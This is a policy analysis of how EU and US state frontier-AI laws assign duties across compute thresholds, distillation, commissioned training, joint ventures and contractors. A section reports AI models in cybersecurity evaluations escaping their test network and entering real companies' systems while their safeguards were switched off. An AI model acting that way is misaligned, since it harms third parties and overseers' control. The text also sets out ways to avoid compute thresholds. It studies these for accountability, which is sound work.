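The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the new provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

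Suppose a company downloads a model that took 8×10^24 FLOP to train and trains it further with another 4×10^24. The added training equals half of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from, which brings the new model's total to 1.2×10^25 FLOP. This is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, although neither company used that much by itself.

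If the second company adds 2.5×10^24, the total is 1.05×10^25, still above the threshold. But the added compute is only 31% of the original, so the second company isn't a provider under the one-third test. The first company is the provider of the original model, which is below 10^25. Based on compute alone, nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the finished model. This gap is small because it exists only when the original took between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25, and the total can't exceed about 1.33×10^25. The one-third test is also only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

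A series of modifications could be a bigger problem. If four unrelated companies improve a 3×10^25 model in turn, each adding 9×10^24, their combined work is 120% of the original training compute. Each company has added only 30%, or less if it measures its work against the version it received, and the one-third test counts each company's work separately unless one is acting for another. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are large enough to pass the test today and says it may change its approach.

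California doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the one-third test. As Orrick describes the law, a small modification to a model that took more than 10^26 operations produces another model above that threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* defines the developer as whoever "trained or initiated the training" of the model, which leaves some doubt about whether a company that only fine-tunes the model counts. Either way, the $500 million revenue test would exempt most small companies from most of the duties.

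### Distillation and merging

A student model made by distillation can take far less computing to train than its teacher did. The Commission doesn't require the student's developer to count the computing that went into training the teacher. But the developer must count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, and a teacher's outputs would often qualify.

Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3×10^24 FLOP. If a dense teacher with 500 billion parameters generated all of the tokens, that took another 2 × 5×10^11 × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP, so the total is 1.3×10^25 and the student is above the EU threshold. If the teacher generated only a fifth of the tokens, the total is 5×10^24 and the student is well below the threshold.

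The student's developer may not be able to do this calculation. If it pays another company for the outputs, it knows how many tokens it bought but often not how many parameters the teacher has. The teacher's owner knows the size of its model but may not know that a customer is training on the outputs.

Before the guidelines came out, Harned described a way to exploit distillation. A company could train a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in the EU, and sell only a smaller student there. The guidelines confirm that the teacher's training wouldn't count towards the student's total. Harned thought the strategy might still fail because the EU can classify a model based on its capabilities. That remains the main safeguard, but it would require the Commission to examine the student's capabilities, which a simple numerical test is supposed to make unnecessary.

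Merged models are easier to count. Developers can combine separately trained models by averaging or otherwise mixing their weights, and the result is sometimes better than any of the originals. The Commission adds together the computing used to produce all the merged weights. Two models that took 7×10^24 and 6×10^24 operations would produce one with a total of 1.3×10^25. If both came from the same base model, it would make sense to count the base model's computing only once, though the guidelines don't cover this.

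The merging rule also applies to DiLoCo, in which sites train separate copies of a model between exchanges. A developer would have to add together the computing used to train all the copies, even if it claimed that they were several small models.

Models can also work together without merging. Harned describes a "mixture of agents", in which several models receive each other's answers and improve on them. Six openly available models combined this way beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models respond to instructions. The six models keep their own weights, so the merging rule doesn't apply. Under a law that counts training compute model by model, the system would count as six smaller models rather than one large one.

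### Thresholds as a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, defend thresholds as a filter largely on the grounds that the alternatives are worse as a first step. Tests of a model's capabilities are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but they are expensive, there is no standard set, and a developer can get reliable results only after training the model. It is also difficult to prove that a model can't do something.

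Even a threshold used only as a filter has to be set at roughly the right level. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, the contractor could make an equally good model nine months later with 6×10^25 FLOP, and the cloud in country C could do the whole run by itself. The run would then be below California's threshold without being split. They also cite improvements after pretraining that are equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and suggest setting the threshold lower to leave a margin for them.

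They also mention proposals to monitor computing below the threshold, so that regulators could notice runs that developers had divided or outsourced. This would help regulators detect the contractor's use of two clouds. It would help less with distillation or the mixture of agents, because the law doesn't add the computing together even if a regulator knows about all of it.

### Using the company as the trigger

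A law can avoid some of these calculations by applying to companies above a certain size. Ball doesn't propose this in his Hyperdimensional essay, but his reasoning supports it. He thought the threshold in President Biden's order was a reasonable way to get four leading companies to talk to the government about their plans. If those companies are the target, their revenue or spending on AI may identify them more reliably than the size of any one training run.

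Ball also cites OpenAI's o1 models from 2024, which performed better when they had more time to work on a question. He thought SB 1047 would probably not have covered the first two of these models, although the bill was meant for the next generation of leading models. A company-based law would have covered OpenAI whether it used its computing to train the models or to run them.

A company trigger works well when one large company divides its own work. The company can use ten clouds, distil one model into another or merge several models, and its revenue stays the same. The regulator still needs to know about the individual models, but it doesn't need to add up their computing to tell whether the law applies.

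It is much less effective when the work passes between companies. According to Harned, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70–100 million at the prices of the time. On that estimate, the contractor's run would cost $84–120 million. A firm with $300 million in revenue could take on the job, as could one with wealthy investors and no revenue. Either firm's model would cross California's compute threshold, but most of SB 53 would not apply because neither firm would be a large frontier developer.

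A spending trigger would work better for the well-funded start-up if legislators set it low enough. SB 1047 included such a test for individual models, whose training had to cost more than $100 million as well as use more than 10^26 operations. Ball points out that this would have automatically raised the compute threshold as computing got cheaper. But the cost test would have exempted the contractor if its run was at the lower end of Clark's range.

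Combining the figures of related companies would stop a large developer from using a subsidiary to stay below a threshold. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* says that the law's revenue test includes a developer's affiliates. An independent contractor isn't normally an affiliate of its customer, so the customer could have billions in revenue without the contractor becoming a large developer.

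## Which company answers for commissioned training

The customer's billions would count if the law treated the customer as a developer. In the invented example, the firm in country A ordered and paid for the model, the contractor in country B trained it, and two clouds supplied the chips. The EU puts its duties on the company that brings the finished model to market, which would usually be the firm in country A. California, New York and Illinois put theirs on whoever trained the model or "initiated" its training. That covers the contractor and may also cover the firm in country A.

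### Who is a provider in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider". Article 3(3) defines a provider as any person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study, cites the phrase about having a system developed as an example of why the definition's limits need close attention.

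A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines include offering the model for download, letting customers use it over a network, copying it onto a customer's own machines, and building it into a chatbot or mobile app.

The guidelines also apply the definition to several ways of making a model:

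- If company B develops a model for company A, and A places it on the market, A is the provider.
- If A uploads its own model to a website that C runs, A is the provider and C is not.
- If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself.

The Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment.

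### Who is a developer in the three states

California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer". The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments aligning it with California's law. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois' SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes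 as the third comprehensive state law of this kind.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model if the training itself crosses the computing threshold, regardless of how much computing that person used. The California and New York laws instead apply the threshold to the computing the person used.

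The states also treat the word "person" differently. Illinois and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define it to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53 doesn't define it.

Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer". New York and Illinois have also adopted California's test for this status, which is $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All three laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, directly or through other companies. A contractor with $300 million in revenue would therefore meet the test if it had a sister company with $250 million.

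Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing those risks, and in Illinois they will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

### Commissioned training

If the client sells the model in the EU under its own name, the client is the provider rather than the contractor. But it needs the contractor's help to comply. The client has to estimate the training compute before the main run starts, and the contractor has the figures. If the model poses systemic risk, the client also has to protect it against theft, although the weights are on machines that the contractor rents. The client can deal with both problems in the contract if it identifies them before signing.

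Another passage in the guidelines makes the contractor's position less certain. When an "upstream actor" develops a model and first supplies it to a "downstream actor" on the EU market, the Commission treats the upstream company as the provider. A contractor paid to deliver finished weights to a client in the EU fits that description fairly well. The example of company A and company B points to the client as the provider instead, but only when the client places the model on the market. It would be sensible to distinguish a contractor working to order from a company selling its own product, but the guidelines don't do so explicitly.

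Under the three state laws, the contractor has clearly trained the model. The cloud providers probably have not, because they only supply computing for others to use. The client is harder to classify, because none of the laws explains what it means to initiate training.

On a broad reading, a company initiates training by ordering and paying for it. On a narrow reading, it does so by starting the run, and the law mentions initiating so that it applies before the run is finished. California and New York also cover a person who "intends to use" enough computing, which fits the narrow reading because that phrase also concerns unfinished runs.

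Even if the broad reading is right, a client in California or New York could argue that it hasn't used any computing power, because the contractor rented the chips. A court might reply that paying a contractor to use chips counts as using them. The client couldn't make its argument in Illinois.

Suppose a client with $20 billion in revenue commissions training from a contractor with $300 million. If only the contractor counts as a developer, there is no large developer, and nobody has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If the client counts as a developer too, it has all the duties of a large developer.

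The laws also don't specify how two developers of the same model should share the work. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, so the contractor's delivery to its client may count as deployment. The contractor would then have to publish a report on its own website by the time it hands over the weights. Handovers made mainly to develop or evaluate the model are exempt, which would help a contractor that delivers a half-finished model for the client to train further.

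### A joint venture

Suppose two companies train a model together. Each uses 6×10^25 operations on its own chips, and they combine their updates during training. If they set up a separate company to do the training, that company is the obvious developer, and in the EU it is the provider if it also sells the model. If they work together under a contract instead, who is responsible depends on the law.

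The EU would usually treat the coordinator as the provider. The choice is harder if the partners are equals and each sells the model under its own name. Both might then be providers, since each helped develop the model and placed it on the market.

In California, each partner could argue that it used only 6×10^25 operations, too few to make it a frontier developer. If that argument succeeded, the partners would have trained a frontier model that has no frontier developer. A court could avoid this result by treating the venture as a person, but SB 53 doesn't require that. The New York and Illinois laws do, so the partners would count as one developer there.

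The laws count a controlling partner's revenue but don't define control. A partner that owns 60% of a joint company presumably controls it, so that partner's revenue counts. If three partners own a third each, perhaps none of them controls it. Three companies with $10 billion each in revenue could then own a developer with no revenue, which would have only the basic duties, even in New York and Illinois.

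New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. If a company trains a model with one of them, the exemption covers the university but not the company.

### The sale of finished weights

A company might also train a model on its own initiative, sell the weights to a single buyer and delete its copy. If the buyer is on the EU market, the seller is the provider and is therefore responsible. If the sale takes place elsewhere and the buyer later builds the model into a product for the EU, the seller is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU, which a clause in the sales contract can do. The buyer is then the provider instead.

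Under the Commission's one-third test, a buyer that modifies the model heavily becomes the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible after a modification, and suggests contract terms for dividing the burden. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that a company selling an AI system can have its own duties in addition to those of the company that provided the model inside it. Several companies in a chain can therefore be responsible for different things.

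Under the state laws, the seller is a developer because it trained the model, and it must publish a report when it sells the model. But a developer's duty to report incidents and a large developer's plan for managing risks both apply to "its" frontier models. After the sale, the seller can argue that the model is no longer its own, and the buyer can argue that it isn't a developer because it neither trained the model nor initiated the training. If the buyer also trains frontier models itself, the one it bought probably counts as one of its own, and this problem does not arise.

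New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and to renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. This should at least alert the regulator to a sale. By statute, the statement must include the developer's name, offices, owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to name the buyer unless the regulator asks. The buyer doesn't have to file anything unless it is also a large frontier developer.

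It is also unclear who counts as the developer if the buyer fine-tunes the model a little. In California and New York, the buyer probably hasn't used enough computing to qualify. Illinois came close to settling the question with the General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May. It excluded a model's original trainer from the definition of developer when an unaffiliated person created a modified version. The person who modified the model could be the developer of that version instead.

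The final Act doesn't contain this clause. Taken literally, it could have released the original developer from its duties as soon as anyone else modified the model, which might happen within hours of a popular open model's release. The clause was probably meant to release the developer only from responsibility for the modified version.

### A new company with little revenue

A company founded in March 2027 with $2 billion from investors could easily afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations that year. In all three states it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment isn't revenue and the company had no revenue in 2026. Even if it earned $600 million in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

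New York's bill originally defined large developers by their computing, but amendments replaced this with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A test based on computing could cover a new company from its first large training run.

Pooling affiliates' revenue helps if a rich company controls the new one, but the regulator has to know who owns it. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers that are privately held to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The list would help identify owners, but a regulator will get it only from companies that already accept that they are large, not from one whose size depends on who owns it.

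The EU's definition of a provider doesn't depend on revenue, so the new company would have the same role there as an old one.

The table assumes that the model is above every compute threshold and that each law reaches the companies involved.

| Arrangement | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned training | Client, if it places the model on the market; contractor usually not | Contractor; possibly the client too | Contractor; possibly the client too | Contractor; client more likely than in the other states |
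| Joint venture without a separate company | Usually the coordinator; possibly both partners | Possibly nobody, if each partner used less than 10^26 | Both partners, as one developer | Both partners, as one developer |
| Sale of finished weights | Seller, unless it ruled out use in the EU; then a buyer that builds the model into a product for the EU | Seller at the time of sale; possibly nobody later | Seller, which must refile if large; possibly nobody later | Seller, which must refile if large; possibly nobody later |
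| New company with little revenue | New company | New company, with basic duties only | New company, with basic duties only | New company, with basic duties only |

### Models that never reach the market

Under the EU's AI Act, a contractor that trains a model and never sells it isn't a provider. This is reasonable if the client becomes the provider, but the client may decide not to release the model, and the contractor may keep a copy. As long as neither places the model on the market, the Act's duties for providers don't apply to either, however capable the model is. The state laws handle this better, because they count a company that trains a frontier model as a developer whether or not it sells anything.

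The EU covers some models that a company uses only internally. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would cover a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, but might not cover a laboratory that uses one only for its own research. It could be hard to say, though, when research becomes essential to a product.

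In all three states, large frontier developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. Commissioned training can leave a model's internal use unreported. If the client uses the model internally but doesn't count as its developer, the client has nothing to report, and neither does the contractor, because it doesn't use the model.

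### When the responsible company can't pay

New York caps civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, sets the same limits. A $1 million penalty would be only about 1% of the estimated cost of the contractor's run, so most companies that can train such a model can pay it. But in both texts these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law without risking that fine.

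Compensation is a bigger problem. The state laws address incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A contractor with $50 million in assets could pay at most 5% of a $1 billion claim, and it might have closed down after delivering the model.

New York's law doesn't let victims sue under it, but leaves their rights under other laws intact. It also leaves a large frontier developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A rich client could therefore blame a contractor that has no money, and if the court agreed, the victims might recover very little.

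### Sharing responsibility

One remedy is to make the client and the contractor jointly liable. Victims could then claim the whole $1 billion from the client, which would have to recover the contractor's share itself. The client would have good reason to choose a careful contractor and check its work. New York and Illinois have taken a step in this direction by treating a group that acts in concert as a single developer, but they don't specify which member has to pay.

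Under a control test, responsibility would depend on who makes the important decisions: what to train, when to stop and whether to release the model. The Commission already uses a limited version of this test, considering who controls the weights when it is unclear whether the original provider or another company has modified a model. This matters when a customer fine-tunes a model over a network, since the customer supplies the data but the provider may keep the weights.

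In the invented example, the contractor would control the weights during training and the client would control them after delivery. This suits security duties, because each company would be responsible for the model while it could protect it. It works less well for liability if the client can make all the decisions and leave the weights with a company that has no assets, so a control test would have to consider decisions as well as possession. The states could also extend their definition of an affiliate to cover control by contract, so that a contractor working entirely under one client's direction would have that client's revenue counted with its own.

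Duties could also follow the weights, so that whoever bought a model took over responsibility for it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done this in part. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning was large enough. A broader rule would solve the problems posed by the sale of a model and by clients that use a commissioned model internally.

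The rule would work badly for models that anyone can download. Thousands of people may have the weights, and most of them couldn't carry out a proper risk assessment. A legislature could limit the rule to private sales, or to companies that offer the model to large numbers of users.

The main objection to all of these remedies is that they could burden people who have little influence over the model. A small firm might earn $200,000 for a few days of fine-tuning. If it were jointly liable for $1 billion in damage, it would have to buy expensive insurance or refuse the work, and large developers would probably bring the work in-house. At least 70 participants contributed machines to Covenant-72B, an open project, and few would have done so if each had been liable for whatever the model did. The EU's practice of holding the coordinator responsible avoids this problem.

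State politicians take the objection seriously. SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also state that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Governor Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from February, would instead protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

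The objection is strong against making every contributor liable, but much weaker against covering a client that orders a training run of more than 10^26 operations, because such a client is spending something like $100 million and can afford legal advice. The states could cover it by defining "initiated" to include commissioning, without adding duties for small contractors or volunteers.

New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and might be able to clarify the word. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Including commissioning in the definition would make it easier for companies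 to tell in advance, because the client signs the contract before the run begins. Outsiders would find it harder to verify that the law applies, because the contract is usually private.

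## Data work and testing bought from contractors

Private contracts also govern the smaller jobs a developer buys from other companies, such as labelling data or testing a model. The state laws on frontier developers don't cover a company that only does these jobs, so its duties on safety, staff and accidents depend mostly on the general law where it works and the contract terms its client set.

### Who works for the developer

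Data-labelling companies hire people to tag images, write sample answers and judge a model's outputs. Some have their own offices and staff, as the outsourcing company Sama does in Nairobi. Others find freelancers online. A labelling company can also pass part of a job to a subcontractor, which may hire its own freelancers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that much of this work goes to low-paid workers with insecure jobs in poorer countries. They suggest that AI companies may gain more from differences between countries' laws than from doing the work themselves.

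Other contractors build environments for reinforcement learning. An environment could consist of a copy of a travel website, a task (book the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday) and a program that checks whether the model has done it. If the program accepts a booking for the wrong day, the developer will reward a mistake and the model can learn that the date doesn't matter. The contractor therefore has some influence over how the finished model behaves.

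Outside testers need access to a model to look for dangerous abilities and other faults, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Developers also hire people to test their rivals' products. Constantin (2026), in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*, relays WIRED's finding that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to check how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled conversations about suicide, drugs and sex.

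Money and instructions pass down these chains, and data and test results come back up, but the people involved often aren't told who the client is. When a tester posing as a teenager talks to a company's chatbot, the company can't tell that a competitor is paying for the test. A freelancer at the end of a long chain may never learn whose model the work is for.

The developer has the same difficulty in the other direction. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge of risks also tends to stay inside each company, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Some risks appear only when several companies' work is combined, so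 perhaps no company could have warned the others.

It is hard to say how long these chains usually are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have written a good deal about AI supply chains as an idea but have documented relatively few actual relationships between companies. Much of what the public knows comes from lawsuits and accidents.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Sama's staff in Nairobi removed violent and hateful posts from Facebook between 2019 and 2023. This was content moderation rather than AI training, but Sama also labelled AI data for Meta, Facebook's parent company. Either job would raise much the same legal question of whether workers can sue a foreign client in the country where they did the work, even if that client never employed them.

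Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama, Meta and Meta's Irish subsidiary in 2022. He says working conditions were poor, his pay was irregular and Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. He asked the court to declare that the companies had "jointly and severally" violated the moderators' constitutional rights, which would make each company answerable for the whole violation (Kenya Law, 2023). About 185 other moderators sued in March 2023 after Sama dismissed them. They allege that they were then blacklisted at Majorel, Meta's next contractor. The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

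Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and was not the moderators' direct employer. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case because it was too early to do so (JURIST, *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue*, 2023). Meta appealed, and the moderators' lawyer told the Court of Appeal that a foreign company can now carry on business in Kenya without an office there (The Citizen, *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*). In September 2024 the court ruled that both cases could go ahead.

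The labour court had suspended the moderators' dismissals and ordered that they continue to receive their salaries until the case was over. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this. According to The Citizen, the earlier orders were set aside because the judge had made final orders at a preliminary stage.

The appeal therefore established that workers can sue the client in Kenya, but not that the client owes them anything. Rulings due in February 2026 were delayed, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), and the labour court later ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the larger case is due back in court on 19 October 2026. More than four years after Motaung sued, the court had not decided whether Meta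 was liable.

The dispute is partly about who controlled the work. Meta says Sama handled employment, and the workers disagree. Meta also says it requires contractors to pay more than the local industry standard and to provide on-site support from trained practitioners. Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. If the moderators are right about their conditions, either the contract terms were too weak or nobody enforced them.

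Meta, the client, had economic power over workers it didn't employ. In April 2026 it ended what Sama called a "major engagement" in Nairobi, and Sama announced layoffs affecting 1,108 people as a result.

Cobbe and colleagues describe how the EU's Court of Justice has approached a similar problem in data protection law. The court looks at what each company actually does, whatever the contract calls it. A company can be responsible for how others handle personal data even if it never has access to the data, but it isn't usually responsible for parts of the chain it doesn't influence. Kenyan courts don't have to follow this approach, but it would suit a case in which one company signs the employment contracts and another sets many of the requirements.

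The allegations became public mainly because workers went to court. Neither company appears to have been legally required to publish complaints about working conditions, so the public might have heard much less about them if Motaung had stayed silent.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data. It is three years old and worth about $10 billion, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which compete with one another. Nolan reported on 2 April 2026 that Mercor had confirmed a security breach that might have exposed company and user data (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

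The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source program that many other companies use. Mercor controlled its own systems but not LiteLLM's development, and its clients controlled neither. The weakness was two steps up the supply chain from the AI developers, roughly where Cobbe and colleagues expect a company to lose track of its suppliers.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach. According to Benzinga, OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. OpenAI said its users' data was unaffected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. It also states that the breach exposed developers' training methods, which OpenAI had not confirmed at the time.

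Mercor had to worry about both personal information and its clients' data. US state laws generally require a company to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information about them. If a client's labelling instructions or training data contain no such information, the duty to tell the client will usually come from the contract, and the client doesn't have to tell the public. Such a leak also wouldn't normally count as a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53. In its summary of the law, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) mentions unauthorised access to a model's weights, but a labelling company doesn't usually have the weights.

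Contractors also have a commercial reason to say as little as possible. Mercor's confirmation came before Meta's suspension became widely known, and another contractor could easily conclude that being honest loses customers. A contract can reduce the incentive to stay quiet by making a late report cost the contractor much more than a prompt one.

### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical test, a model has to obtain information from an invented company on a simulated network. In the spring of 2026, some of the machines used in these tests had internet access that they weren't supposed to have, and one of the invented companies shared its name with a real website. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies.

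The news came out over seven weeks:

- On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its past test runs, because OpenAI had just disclosed a separate incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Within a day Anthropic had found six runs in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April.
- On 27 July, it told Irregular and contacted the organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.
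- On 30 July, it published Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- In late July, Irregular told the other developers.
- On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and Meta followed on 5 August.
- On 18 September, Bloomberg reported Google's confirmation that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The Wall Street Journal had broken the story.

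Meta and Anthropic described their responsibility differently. Irregular ran the test network and chose the invented name. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic called the cause a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, and it acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections and read the records more thoroughly. It promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

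In practice, control was divided between Irregular and the developers. Irregular could have cut the connection, as Semafor reports it has since done for all the models it tests. The developers supplied the models, and OpenAI and Anthropic switched off some safeguards to measure what their models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Switching them off was reasonable only if the network was sealed, which the developers had not checked.

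None of the companies cited a law that required it to publish. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the Wall Street Journal the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm to the hacked companies. Google said those companies had been notified.

California's reporting duty probably didn't apply either. According to the National Law Review's summary, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and no deaths or injuries have been reported. A model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls can also count, but the companies didn't describe that. Even when the duty applies, a developer has to tell the state rather than the public, and Irregular would not have to report.

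One advantage of sharing a contractor was that Irregular could check its work for other clients and warn them once Anthropic had found the problem. But Irregular delayed its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, until its customers had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes". Until then, it had not confirmed that the disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue, and for weeks the public had heard about what looked like separate failures at several AI companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this was substantially one problem at one supplier.

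The number of incidents is still unclear. The Record notes that Irregular used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving a total, and quotes a computer scientist who found "a lot of marketing spin" in the report. Adding up the developers' own figures wouldn't give a reliable total, because models from different companies may have entered the same real company's systems.

### Passing duties down by contract

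A flow-down clause is meant to extend safety duties beyond the first contractor. Suppose a developer requires a labelling company to protect its data, allow inspections and report any leak within five days. If the contract has a flow-down clause, the labelling company must put the same terms in its contract with any subcontractor, and the subcontractor must put them in its contracts with anyone it hires.

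EU data protection law requires a company that handles personal data for a client to get the client's permission before using a subcontractor, and to bind the subcontractor to the same data protection duties. If the subcontractor fails to meet them, the company remains liable to the client. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't seem to have an equivalent for safety duties, so developers have to negotiate their own terms with contractors.

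If one company leaves the clause out of its contracts, the subcontractors below it aren't bound. The developer usually has no contract with the subcontractor, so it can claim only against the labelling company, which may not have enough money to pay. Some suppliers won't accept the clause. Cobbe and colleagues note that large providers of AI services typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and a small labelling company can't expect one of them to adopt its client's terms. Open-source software is harder still to cover, because its users often have only a public licence that disclaims responsibility. Even perfect flow-down clauses between the AI developers, Mercor and its subcontractors might not have bound anyone who worked on LiteLLM.

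A clause can also give a duty to someone who can't carry it out. A freelancer labelling photographs can keep them confidential but can't assess what the finished model might do. Cobbe and colleagues argue more broadly that a proper risk assessment requires knowing how an AI system was made and how people will use it, and that often no single company knows both.

Audit rights allow the client to inspect a contractor's premises, records or computer logs. They work best for easily verified facts, such as whether staff received their wages or whether a network is connected to the internet. They are less reliable for rare events. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six that went wrong, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Software can read more than a person, but Irregular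 points out that records of simulated attacks are expected to be full of suspicious behaviour. A client's auditor also can't normally see the contractor's work for other clients, so auditors from four clients could each find one odd event and miss the pattern.

Incident-reporting terms set out what a contractor must report, to whom and how quickly. The deadline normally runs from discovery, so it does little if nobody is checking for incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it until July. A contract requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have made no difference before then.

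Delays also add up along the chain. If a freelancer's employer, a subcontractor and a labelling company each have five days to tell the company above them, news of a serious incident could take 15 days to reach the developer. California then gives the developer another 15 days from its own discovery to tell the state. A court might decide that the developer discovered the incident when its contractor did, but developers would be unwise to rely on either interpretation. A contract could avoid the problem by requiring the company at the bottom of the chain to notify the developer directly.

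Confidentiality is also a problem, because a tester may need one client's permission before it warns another. Irregular now wants companies to agree, before anything goes wrong, on a framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts. It also plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. This documentation is less ambitious than the framework but probably more useful, because one line stating whether the machines had internet access might have exposed the misunderstanding before the tests began. Contracts could go further and require a tester to warn every client affected by a shared fault, and a regulator if the fault affected people outside the test.

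### Making the client answer

All these terms depend on the client having enough reason to enforce them. Joint liability is one way to give it that reason. A second, long-established way comes from the US clothing industry, where manufacturers often hire small workshops to do the sewing.

The Fair Labor Standards Act prohibits companies from shipping goods across state lines if the workers who made them didn't receive the minimum wage or overtime pay. In the 1990s the US Labor Department began to use this rule against clothing manufacturers. To get its clothes released, a manufacturer could pay the missing wages and agree to monitor its contractors. It didn't employ the workers, but it had a strong reason to settle quickly because shops were waiting for the clothes.

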